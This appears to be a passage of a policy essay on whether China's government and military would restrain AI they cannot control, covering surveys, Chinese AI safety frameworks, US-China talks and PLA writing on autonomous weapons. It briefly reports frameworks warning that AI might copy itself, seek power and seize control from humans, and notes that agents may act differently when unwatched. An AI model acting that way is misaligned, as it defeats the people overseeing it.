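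Horowitz argues that how an organization adopts a technology often matters at least as much as the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, while the Japanese and US navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. He expects that armies will need staff trained to check that AI systems are reliable, and will have to change whom they promote. A ruler who promotes people for their loyalty will probably be short of such staff. The regimes with the most reason to replace soldiers with AI may therefore be the worst at noticing when it malfunctions.

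### Could the public restrain either kind of government?

If rulers can't be relied on to restrain themselves, their publics might restrain them. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online about military AI between January 28 and March 2, 2026. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries and territories, of which only China is not a democracy.

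Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is the midpoint. Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were lethal, the most extreme being a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements about AI in general, including that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, and that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. The average answers were as follows.

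| | All six military uses | Autonomous killing | Risk of losing control over our lives | Possible threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 4.20 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.11 | 5.33 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 5.12 | 4.85 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 5.31 | 5.65 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 5.27 | 5.59 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 5.05 | 5.03 |
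| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.74 | 5.54 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 5.34 | 5.60 |

Chinese respondents were the most favorable to military AI overall and the least worried about losing control over their lives. That worry is much broader than losing control of an AI system, since people could hand over their decisions to one that obeys them perfectly. The form of government doesn't explain much of the support for weapons, because respondents in Taiwan, a democracy, were slightly more favorable to autonomous killing than those in China. Respondents in both places also expected the most benefit from AI, and this expectation was the best predictor of support for military uses across the whole survey.

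Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support. Jungherr and colleagues treat the national averages as approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. Some Chinese respondents may also have given answers they thought were safe. On average, Chinese respondents rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at 6.17 out of 7.

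Respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use, after controlling for their other attitudes. They may think their country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, or they may simply think AI is important. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. If it's the first, warning the public about AI could add to the pressure to race.

Jungherr and colleagues didn't study whether governments respond to public opinion. Public fear has sometimes helped restrain governments. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with mobilizing support for arms control. But the survey suggests the public would, at best, restrain only some military uses of AI. Autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country surveyed, yet its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom.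 The researchers didn't ask respondents what chance of losing control of a military AI system they would accept.

Public protest can sway the Chinese government. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how protests against Covid controls broke out across the country in November 2022, amid growing economic strain, before the government announced a sweeping relaxation on December 7. But lockdowns disrupted people's lives every day, while few people would know about a reckless training run at a military laboratory. Secrecy also weakens the influence of public opinion in democracies, although voters there can learn more from leaks, hearings and lawsuits.

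### Spending on political obedience

An authoritarian government might spend heavily on keeping AI politically obedient and still do little about loss of control, because the two aims require different tests. An official can check a chatbot's politics by asking about forbidden subjects and reading the answers. Testing for loss of control is harder because engineers have to find out what an agent does with passwords and internet access when it has no sign that anyone is watching, and whether they can stop it. A laboratory whose funding depends on the political test has little reason to pay for the harder one.

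Some of the spending on political control of AI would also help keep it under human control. Training that makes a model follow the party line may also make it better at following instructions generally. China has an algorithm registry in which large platforms must file details of recommendation systems that could sway public opinion. If one of those systems went wrong, officials would at least know whom to contact.

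But an authoritarian government can spend almost any amount of money on political surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A less sensitive system would miss more opponents, and a more sensitive one would anger more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI won't remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behavior to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data. A regime that keeps trying to solve the problem will always have a use for more engineers, who won't be working on how to shut down a misaligned model.

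Political control can also make an AI system harder to stop. Anyone who can switch off the ruler's security system can disarm the ruler, so a ruler who fears plotters will trust very few people with the switch. If the system starts to misbehave, the engineers who notice will have to contact one of those people, who may suspect them of attempting a coup. A ruler who mainly feared the AI would want every engineer on duty to be able to shut it down, but rulers who have spent their careers surviving plots will probably worry about the engineers first.

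## What have Chinese leaders said about loss of control, and what have they required?

China is the most important test of whether authoritarian rulers refuse AI they cannot control, because one party commands the army and the regulators, and Chinese companies build models close to the frontier. Chinese leaders have said since 2023 that AI must remain under human control. It is harder to tell what they mean, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that resists shutdown, a hacked data center or a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen. The speaker's rank, the intended audience and the surrounding text help show which meaning is intended.

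### What the leaders said

For years, senior Party officials asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) infers from context that they meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

Scientists used language closer to loss of control. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, coauthored a paper arguing that AI that improved itself until it far surpassed people would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. That September, an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms came from a single ministry and were not legally binding. In October 2023, Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the state, introduced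 a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the phrase almost word for word.

A few weeks after that, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in the United Kingdom. The declaration put no new requirements on its signatories. As Sheehan points out, Chinese officials also feared that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the risks.

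The Party's most authoritative statement for a domestic audience came in July 2024, in the resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years. In the Party's English translation, the resolution calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It doesn't define safety, but it puts the clause in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and mentions AI-generated content in a separate section. This placement suggests that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public and not political content, and Sheehan is confident that it does.

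It is less clear whether the threats include loss of control. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, came closer to mentioning it when it called for technology to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

In April 2025, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Party. He warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The warning was given at the highest level of Chinese politics, but it is vague enough to cover mass unemployment as well as an AI system that escapes its operators. The detailed warnings come from lower in the hierarchy.

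### The two safety frameworks

The first detailed warning was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260 is a committee that writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The last risk the framework lists is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

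TC260 classed this as an ethical risk. Its technical measures against ethical risks were to check training data and outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors with emergency controls. Emergency controls might help stop a system that misbehaves, but neither measure would help a developer find out beforehand if a model was seeking power. The framework also makes a more promising proposal, that developers should register any system above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity and protect it at every stage from design to maintenance. The framework's principles also include a commitment to "prioritize the innovative development of AI".

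Framework 2.0, from September 2025, describes the danger in much the same way. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its warning that a sudden leap in intelligence could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control". The remedies changed more. Version 2.0 adds preventing loss of control to its governing principles, and its recommendations go beyond circuit breakers and human decisions at critical stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and operators should keep logs of what it does. Logs would help an operator reconstruct an agent's misconduct, although AISI's incident in July 2026 shows that someone also needs to monitor the agent while it is running.

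A circuit breaker works only on copies of a model that the developer runs. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't switch those copies off. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models. But the only countermeasure it proposes is to get better at assessing how flaws spread from those models.

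The boldest interpretation of Framework 2.0 came from Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-affiliated Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's official website. According to Jiang, the commentary called the framework a "major leap" because its core objective had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. It also presented the framework as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A researcher can't commit the government to anything, but the regulator chose to publish the commentary, so it evidently doesn't object to people discussing human extinction in connection with its work. The regulator's own announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, is much drier and calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" that balances innovation with governance.

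### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer and Sheehan recount that the United States sent some of its most technical people to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities. The talks stalled. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their summaries of the meeting. The agreement covers one decision that neither country was likely to hand to a machine, and it places no limits on the AI systems they build.

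AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) cites Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but the report contains nothing about human control.

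Xi then made a state visit to Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet is almost identical on these points, judging by the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But it uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" and does not mention such an agreement.

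At the White House, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Neither government's text on the AI dialogue mentions human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's statement with a social media post in which Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning without new guardrails.

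On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Those topics are closely related to loss of control. But a week later, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

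Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi repeats that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article includes no agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a television interview the next day in which Bessent described one. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second commitment is much narrower, since most military decisions are minor.

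The omission from Xinhua's report doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since the Chinese list in September also left out an agreement that the White House reported. But Bessent's spoken account leaves unclear what Xi accepted, and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds counts as being involved. The PLA's writings on autonomous weapons are a better guide to that. Even the stricter version would do little about loss of control in general, because an AI system could escape its operators in a civilian data center without anyone launching a military operation.

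### What the law requires

China's main binding rules on AI are mostly about what people see on their screens.

| Subject of the rule | Date | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Give users control over personalization and promote "positive energy" |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Label AI-generated content and register users under their real names |
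| Generative AI services | July 2023 | Prevent content that threatens national security or social stability |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden tags in the file |

None of these requirements makes developers test whether a model deceives its operators, evades monitoring or resists shutdown. The first two rules do require companies to evaluate the safety or security of their algorithms, but Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' other rights.

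Sheehan and Singer completed their survey of the rules in October 2025 and expected more to follow quickly, so their work can't rule out a binding requirement on loss of control by late 2026. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang doesn't mention one either in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (June 2026). Wang instead emphasizes the legal duty of AI providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", and says that Beijing considers ideological control and regime security central to "AI safety".

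The government also checks whether companies follow its rules on content. Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams audited language models, focusing heavily on their answers to politically sensitive questions. Developers filed 238 generative AI services in the CAC's algorithm registry in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The nearest equivalent for loss of control is a set of voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies announced in early 2025. These are much like the commitments that AI companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul the year before. On this evidence, Chinese law doesn't require developers to test for loss of control, though skipping every such test might violate a developer's voluntary commitments.

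That could change through technical standards, which is how guidance often becomes binding in China. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan for standards to carry out Framework 1.0. By October it had finished some, and the ones Sheehan and Singer mention concern labels on AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of its deployment. Regulators could build on such a standard to impose stricter duties on the most capable systems. They would need more than a registry of public services, which would miss a model that a laboratory ran only for itself.

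Chinese officials can be very strict with AI companies. After the startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. In 2026, the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, and it eventually blocked the deal on national security grounds. Chinese companies lose money and foreign partners because of such measures, so the government's willingness to impose them is evidence of concern. But the concern is about keeping people, secrets and companies in Chinese hands rather than about losing control of AI.

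### Whose warnings are heard

Prominent Chinese scientists can say publicly that humanity might lose control of AI. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, coauthored a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Lan Xue, who chaired the ministry committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, was also a coauthor. The paper urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called for research to shift urgently toward safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

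The government listens to these people. Sheehan observes that academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States because they tend to make up China's official advisory bodies, while company executives dominate the American debate. Xue's committee used the phrase "under human control" before it appeared in Xi's initiative, which suggests that the leadership was paying attention to the committee's views, or at least liked its wording.

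But in the clearest case of experts changing a binding rule, they loosened it. In April 2023, the CAC proposed that companies ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and of everything their models generated, which no developer could have done. Scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, and the internet company Baidu and others quietly lobbied for the same thing. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions, giving critics who wanted faster development a change in the law. Those who wanted more caution have mostly got speeches and guidance. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy by September 2025.

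Critics of the state's own AI fare much worse. Yaqiu Wang describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that big-data surveillance and a national digital identity system would expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Censors have also removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

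Complaints about scams and lost jobs can circulate more freely, especially if people present them as advice on responsible governance. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of unemployment has spread from ordinary people to policy documents and, as far as outsiders can tell, to high officials. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company broke the law by firing an employee because AI had taken over the job.

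Surveys by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Yaqiu Wang warns against taking this result at face value because people in China rarely see criticism of the state's goals. The more lasting difference may be what people worried about AI can do about it. The Chinese government has crushed independent advocacy groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers. If a state laboratory ignored Framework 2.0, Yao could advise the leadership to intervene, but no independent group could openly campaign or sue to force an intervention.

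### Three readings of the record

If the concern is real, which is the first reading, it should appear in documents meant for Chinese officials, become more specific as AI improves, and eventually lead to rules or spending that slow somebody down. The record fits the first two predictions. The Third Plenum resolution is a plan for running China, so it is meant for officials, and Framework 2.0 contains far more practical advice than version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer say the Party's fears include the risk that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's", which is essentially the argument that autocrats will restrain AI because they want to survive.

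The third prediction has mostly failed so far. The government has given up almost nothing by issuing guidance, and developers are free to ignore it. Sheehan and Singer think the technical detail may be adding substance to rhetoric that had been mainly symbolic, but they conclude that China weighs the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party slogan: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A government that took this literally would accept any risk of losing control of AI. The slogan long predates concern about frontier AI, so it probably doesn't reflect a considered comparison between the dangers of failing to develop and of losing control. But Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, used it as the title of an analysis of the loosened 2023 rules on generative AI.

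A more cynical reading is that the warnings are empty talk from a country that is behind. The country in second place gains the most if the leader slows down, so if this were right, Beijing would call for restraint, address its calls to foreigners, and lose interest as it caught up. Xi's clearest remarks on human control, in the 2023 initiative and the two meetings with Trump in autumn 2026, were indeed for foreign audiences. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also suggests that Washington was not going to accept Xi's offer, so China ran little risk of having to accept limits itself.

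However, a wish to influence foreigners doesn't explain the domestic documents, or why the warnings continued after China narrowed the gap. The Politburo session and Framework 2.0 both came after DeepSeek's R1, which Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. By July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators were claiming that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but if Chinese leaders believe their own media, they have less reason to feign fear of AI.

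Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* reports official pushback in China against proposals to slow AI down, and skepticism among people who work in technology and policy. If China talked about losing control of AI only to hold back the country in the lead, it should have welcomed these proposals, unless it suspected that a slowdown would freeze it in second place. A government that feared losing control more than falling behind should have welcomed them too. The pushback therefore counts against both explanations in their simplest form. It fits best with a sincere concern that ranks below catching up or staying ahead.

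Singer and Sheehan's own reading is that Chinese policy moves in a cycle, with Beijing tightening its control of technology when it feels strong and loosening it when it feels weak. From 2017 to early 2020, China thought it was catching up, so it invested heavily and regulated little. From 2020 to late 2022, it felt confident. Its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and its economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. During this period, the government cracked down on technology companies and wrote its first AI rules. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then showed that China had fallen behind in language models. Growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government softened its rules on generative AI.

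The cycle explains the binding rules on content fairly well, but it doesn't explain the statements about loss of control. Xi first called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, and the Third Plenum resolution and Framework 1.0 followed in 2024, all while China felt weak and was loosening its rules. One explanation is that statements and guidance don't slow companies down, so a government can issue them even while it is trying to catch up. If the cycle also applied to loss of control, binding rules on it would come only once China felt secure.

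The cycle may not be a reliable pattern, because it rests on only two completed turns and Singer and Sheehan identified it after the fact. They also suggest that officials may have eased off after 2022 partly because they no longer thought chatbots were so dangerous. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, so one forbidden remark about Taiwan threatens the Party less than a social media post that millions of people read.

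Since 2025 the two causes of the cycle have worked against each other, as strong AI companies favor tighter rules and a weak economy favors looser ones. The government tightened its oversight of DeepSeek and made labels on AI-generated content compulsory, but Geopolitechs found in September 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to pass new binding laws. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new AI projects. If commercial funding ended altogether, the state would probably be paying for frontier AI while Beijing saw the economy as weak. On Singer and Sheehan's account, Beijing loosens its rules at such times, so the state could become the main funder when it was least inclined to slow developers down.

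## How much independence does the Chinese military want to give its machines?

If the Chinese state paid for more of the country's AI, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would be an important customer. It has a stronger reason than any civilian ministry to want machines that act without waiting for orders, because the side that waits in combat may lose.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans to modernize in three overlapping stages. "Mechanization" means acquiring modern weapons, "informatization" means connecting them through computers and networks, and "intelligentization" means using AI to process the resulting data and automate the weapons. The PLA expects to fight "intelligentized warfare" at the third stage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on how such a war would work and kept its definitions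 deliberately vague. But PLA writers clearly want AI to make the military faster. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) found that most of the PLA's published AI research aims to improve weapons and "kill chains", the steps from spotting a target to destroying it.

An older principle, "the Party commands the gun," weighs against giving machines independence. Only the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, may mobilize the PLA. A weapon that needs human approval at every step loses much of its speed, but without that approval it may kill people whom nobody in the Party decided to kill. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, compares the PLA's problem to squaring the circle. The operator of an autonomous weapon has to hand control to the software at some point, and this was not acceptable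 under PLA doctrine in 2022.

### Who has the last word

*PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, is the best guide to the PLA's official line. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or Party control, and Lim used combinations of Chinese keywords to count how many of these made particular points.

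| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| State that a human commander has the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Link AI to the quality or management of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

The number of articles about human authority grew mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Their share of all articles that mention AI rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Still, enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the message about human authority, which is Lim's main point.

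The usual justification is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. If PLA writers mean this, better AI won't change their minds, because a more capable machine still can't stand trial. They seldom add that the Party must stay in charge. References to commanders and battlefields outnumber references to Party control by more than 20 to one. Metcalf noticed the same omission in PLA writing on the ethics of AI, and suggests that the writers may take the Party's role for granted. Lim adds that officers who defend human command may also be protecting their profession from both politicians and algorithms.

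A commander can keep final authority without approving every shot. In military jargon, a person "in the loop" approves each attack, a person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can step in, and a person "out of the loop" does neither. *PLA Daily*'s writers accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy, as long as they can still intervene. By this standard, an officer who watched a swarm of drones choose its own targets would still be in command, as would one who approved a machine's plan in two seconds.

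PLA writers disagree about how much independence machines should have. Metcalf describes a 2021 exchange in the newspaper in which one writer predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat. The other replied that the fighting might be unmanned but "combat control must be manned". The editors left the question for readers to work on, which Metcalf takes as a sign that the PLA and the Party were still undecided.

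Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without official approval, so Lim's counts show what the PLA has committed itself to in public, not what officers privately believe or what their units do. A keyword search also can't distinguish a careful argument from a stock phrase that an editor added to be safe.

### Fear of losing control

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read fewer articles than Lim but examined their arguments more closely. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) covered all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI. Forty described uses for it in military decision-making, 27 in unmanned weapons, 14 in influencing what people think and 10 in keeping track of the battlefield.

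Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers. PLA writers warn that unmanned weapons could escape control and act against their operators' intentions, that a system could kill indiscriminately, and that fighting could move too fast for political leaders to stop it from escalating. Some call for keeping a human in the loop.

But the same writers expect AI to take over more of the decisions. Some describe three phases, in which AI first advises commanders, then writes whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions from planning through to combat. They think AI will probably reach the third phase and could surpass most commanders. Others say that humans will remain the "supreme rulers" of the battlefield for the foreseeable future, because they think AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a technological singularity. This is a much weaker basis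 for human command than the argument from responsibility, because it no longer holds once machines become good enough, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023.

A few PLA writers worry about more than malfunctioning weapons. Metcalf reports that in 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science listed among AI's ethical risks a superintelligence that could evolve by itself and might end up "enslaving humanity". In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article in *PLA Daily*, Rong and Hu (2025) ask whether people could supervise and control an AI more capable than they are. Both work at the National Defense University, where China trains its most senior commanders, and Hu is a former major general who designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They write that AGI loses much of its power to deter enemies if commanders don't let it decide when to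 fire, but that if commanders do, machines decide who lives and dies. They conclude that AI must remain under human control but don't explain how.

The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in PLA writing in 2025 and 2026, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Wang and colleagues similarly found little discussion of "uncontrolled AI agency", escalation or weapons of mass destruction in their review of more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, mostly from 16 academic journals.

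Takagi may disagree with Wang and colleagues mainly because they read different kinds of sources. Takagi read essays on military theory, whose authors are supposed to speculate about future wars. Many of the journals that Wang and colleagues read are about engineering, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and a paper on missile guidance is unlikely to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Wang and colleagues offer other explanations: PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians.

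Readers also have to infer what PLA researchers themselves think. Metcalf explains that these researchers avoid making policy recommendations, which are the Party's business, so they often raise a concern by summarizing what Western scholars have said about it. One article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, cited only foreign publications. Rong and Hu similarly rely on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and on American war-gaming research for their most alarming points. Researchers who do this may be politely voicing their own fears, or they may just be reporting a foreign debate. Metcalf had only a handful of somewhat authoritative sources, too few to establish which is more common.

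### The purges

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin is the only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 who remains. He made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

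Lim argues that the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI are connected, because Xi removes commanders he doesn't trust and hopes that machines will make up for the loss. The PLA's purchasing offers some support for this. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 of the PLA's public requests for AI-related products and services from 2023 and 2024. They conclude that it sees software that helps officers make decisions as a way to offset weaknesses in its officer corps.

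However, Xi may distrust officers because they are incompetent or because they are disloyal, and these problems call for different machines. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Software that suggests options could help with all five while leaving the officer in charge. But it would not stop an officer from staging a coup, so a ruler worried about that would want a system that could overrule or replace the officer.

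The procurement requests are evidence of the first kind of distrust, but evidence of the second is weaker. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption persists at high ranks, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty, but this is a forecast. The timing also complicates Lim's argument. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the requests date from at least a year before Zhang and Liu were removed, so the removals can't have caused either and could at most have made an existing plan more attractive.

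Lim doubts that the plan would work, because officers who have watched superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Software that learns from their reports would inherit the errors, as surveillance software does when local officials distort its data. This matters most for decision-support software, which is supposed to compensate for unreliable commanders, and less for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines. The leadership knows that officers lie, and at the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results.

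*PLA Daily* covers biased training data at length. It also covers fabricated data, which came up in six articles in 2025 and 24 in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article connecting the fear of being purged with the quality of military AI. This is probably because nobody can publish that connection, since it would mean blaming Xi's campaign, though it is possible that nobody in the PLA has seen it.

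### From the laboratory to the field

The PLA has tried letting a machine command, but only in a simulation. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a project, made public in 2024, at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. Researchers built a virtual commander that imitates human commanders' experience, ways of thinking and even flaws. They gave it supreme authority in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but strictly confined it to the laboratory.

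Chen contrasts this with the front line, where the PLA is giving machines such as drones and robotic dogs more freedom to move and fire. A drone that misbehaves may kill the wrong people, but it can't mobilize an army, so the Party risks much less by giving it this freedom.

It is hard to tell how much of this freedom exists outside tests. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, The Decoder reported. A parade doesn't show whether a person or the machine decides when to fire. Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using AI for logistics and training. They found only conceptual discussions of faster kill chains and machines that cooperate with one another, and no evidence that either is in use. Nouwens also thinks it is impossible to measure from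 open sources how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

The procurement requests show what the PLA would like to have. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. One person could not closely direct 80 aircraft, so the software would have to make many of the decisions. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes rather than finished weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but they could see only unclassified documents.

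If the PLA hasn't fielded highly autonomous weapons, that may be because it can't make them work. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. The writers, who included PLA officers, defense engineers and civilian academics, complained of poor sensors, weak communications, vulnerable networks, and inadequate standards and testing. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it lacks combat data to train AI on, and some of the military's records are still on paper.

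Some of these experts warned that losing control of AI systems could lead to escalation, but more of their complaints were about systems that nobody could explain or rely on. Those complaints are partly about winning. An army that didn't care about losing control would still want reliable weapons, and would stop worrying once they hit their targets consistently. Metcalf expects the PLA to adopt fully autonomous weapons once it believes it has solved the problem of controlling them, whatever China's diplomats say in public.

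### China's position at the United Nations

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons. It has set out its position mainly in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to prohibit "unacceptable" systems, which have five characteristics. A weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the proposed ban. The examples in the last column are invented.

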